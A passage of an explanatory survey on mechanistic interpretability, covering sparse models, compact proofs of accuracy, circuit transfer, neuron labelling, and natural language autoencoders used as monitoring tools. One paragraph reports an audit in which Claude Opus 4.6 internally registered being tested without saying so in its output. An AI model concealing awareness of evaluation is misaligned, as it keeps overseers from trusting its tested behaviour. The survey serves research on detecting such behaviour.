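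Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and they could not keep the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their main results also concern specially trained networks. A readable sparse model shows that some network does a task in a readable way, but the ordinary network in use may do it differently and make different mistakes. Gao and colleagues report early attempts to link sparse models to existing ordinary ones, which would address this problem.

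### Proofs as a test of understanding

Testing a network on a sample of inputs does not show what it does on the rest, and a person's feeling of having understood it is hard to measure. Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter test of explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They use an explanation of the network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, then measure the proof's length and how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

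The networks are small transformers that output the largest of K numbers. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, the crudest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of how the network works. A far shorter proof uses the explanation that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Attention comes from the final position, so this proof only has to compare the largest number with each possible competitor for each possible final number, which is at most 64³ combinations, or 262,144. The shorter proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower.

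Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations of the network gave better bounds. The main obstacle was what they call structureless error. A weight matrix may consist of a simple pattern plus small, patternless deviations. These largely cancel out on typical inputs, but proving that they do requires checking them one by one, which makes the proof long. A short proof has to add up the worst cases instead, and the sum grows as the calculation moves through the network.

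Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to networks that add numbers modulo a fixed value. They found that the hidden layer in effect performs numerical integration, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle under a curve, so they could bound the layer's behaviour without checking every input. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) applied it to networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

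For the other 55%, the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right but too loose to support a good bound. Wu and colleagues could not get any useful bound from earlier explanations of such networks, even though they had seemed convincing. A threefold saving is also modest when there are only 14,400 inputs to check. These proofs are as close as experiments have come to the exact standard of faithfulness, but they cover only one-layer networks and a task that can be described in one sentence.

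### One task, several mechanisms

To find circuits in larger language models, researchers usually collect examples of a task, search for the connections that matter most on average, and treat the result as the model's method for that task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and wrote 32 versions of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled.

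Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither:

| Task | Both ways | One way | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say who received an object ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to…") | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Say what is in a named box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Add two numbers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continue a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B, found on questions about the first object in a list, had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Transfer weakened as the positions moved further apart. Continuing a repeated sequence is the exception in the table, and it also has the best-understood mechanism of these tasks, the "induction head", which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Huang and colleagues' decompiler recovered the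 same mechanism as a short copying program.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for boxes had only 0.12 on addition. Rai and colleagues then searched for one circuit on a half-and-half mixture of the two tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the separate circuits. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for boxes and 2% in neither. The high faithfulness scores did not reveal that this circuit combined two mechanisms.

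A single compact account of a task may still be possible. The mixture shows that one circuit can serve two purposes, and a one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism contains the other. Even circuits that failed to transfer in either direction typically shared many connections, with a median overlap of 45% (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit). But a combined circuit is only a list of parts. Explaining the behaviour also requires specifying which parts are used on which inputs, which makes the explanation longer. Rai and colleagues therefore propose sorting the examples by which connections they use before looking for circuits.

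Searching for circuits in large models takes a lot of computation, because standard methods estimate the effect of each candidate connection by running the model forwards and backwards. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, instead fit a sparse linear regression to recorded activity, and they apply it to models with up to nine billion parameters. On a benchmark with known circuits, their method was as accurate as the slower ones and used a fraction of the computation. It is faster because it treats a nonlinear process as linear, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that methods which optimise faithfulness directly can offer guarantees that theirs does not.

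### Whole language models

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful than most that everything a language model does can be explained. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers were wrong to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons for lack of space. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of the earlier pessimism to weak tools and flaws in older architectures, and he warns that the exact percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

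A network is much easier to investigate when its parts are understandable, but a full description of it can still be very long. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in its feed-forward layers. Even if each could be described in one line, the list would fill about 41,000 pages and would leave out how the neurons work together.

The labels may also hold for only some inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) notes another of the company's findings, that dropping the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raises its prediction loss by only 2.9%. The author asks which texts were used to measure such figures. Because interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, the author wants to see the same tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that the model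 has to learn from the prompt.

A study of a much smaller model gives this objection some support. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines the hope that a network's weights could be read like a program, valid in every context. A model has many more features than channels to carry them, so features share channels, which creates useless or even harmful connections. Two features may be strongly connected in the weights but never active together on ordinary text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of tokens. An exactly faithful explanation has to include such connections, which might matter on strange inputs, although an explanation that only has to be right on ordinary text can leave them out.

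Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work by decomposing them into interpretable components. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* a shift towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also gives two reasons unrelated to the difficulty: newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less, and recent cases of misbehaviour need investigating now. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar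 turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one of the translation tools, the natural language autoencoder. In it, one copy of the language model under study learns to describe a vector of the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the vector from those words alone. If the reconstruction is good, the text must carry much of the vector's information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity registered that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

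As a form of compression, this is very different from a rule list. Each description is short and readable, but it covers one moment in one conversation, and producing it takes a model as large as the one it describes. Training rewards only good reconstruction, so the text need not be true when read in the ordinary way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by independent methods. The two teams changed course because of a judgement about where effort is most useful. Their decision is evidence that a complete account is hard to get with the methods of the past few years, but it doesn't show whether a compact one exists.

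### Are trained networks the easy cases?

Some researchers expect trained networks to be far more orderly than the worst cases. One argument is that networks favour simple functions even before training. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis tested this in 2018 by trying random weights in a network with seven input bits. Some functions came up repeatedly, and these had short descriptions. If all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits (about 3 × 10³⁸) were equally likely, two random networks would practically never compute the same one. Another argument is that a network that performs well on new data must have learned a regularity, and that the artificial puzzles in the hardness proofs are nothing like the regularities in ordinary data. The decompiled transformers fit this view well, as do Boix-Adserà's networks, from which a limited search recovered small trees.

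Whether a function is simple depends on the language used to describe it. Networks easily learn the majority function, although an exact list of if-then rules for it is enormous. A bias towards simple functions makes it likely that a short description exists in *some* language, perhaps one of weighted sums or waves, as in the networks for modular addition, but it does not guarantee a short list of if-then rules.

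One argument for the opposing view is that language models have memorised names, dates and quotations that no rule predicts, and an account that includes these cannot be much shorter than the facts themselves. Models may also have learned procedures made of many small pieces. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B does arithmetic largely through what they call a bag of heuristics. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as an operand within a certain range, and their combined effect produces the right answer. Each heuristic is a readable rule, but there are a great many of them, even though arithmetic has a short algorithm that children learn at school.

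Both views can be right about different parts of the same model. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but they think the model may plausibly contain short programs for particular tasks. Researchers have found induction heads in real models, which suggests that such programs exist, but Huang and colleagues leave the question to future work.

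The evidence for the second view also mostly concerns whether a short explanation exists, rather than how hard it is to find. A list of memorised dates is long, but it can be compiled simply by asking the network enough questions. NP-hardness concerns the opposite case, where a short explanation exists but takes too long to find. Observing that case in a trained network requires knowing independently that a short explanation exists. The bracket network of depth three comes close, since its correct behaviour has a one-line rule that the decompiler failed to find. However, the decompiler failed because of a technical assumption about layer normalisation, not because the search took too long.

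Proving that a short description is impossible, rather than just not found, requires a lower bound for the particular network. Hadad and colleagues computed such bounds for subnetworks of some image classifiers. No comparable bound is known for the rules or programs that would describe an ordinary language model.
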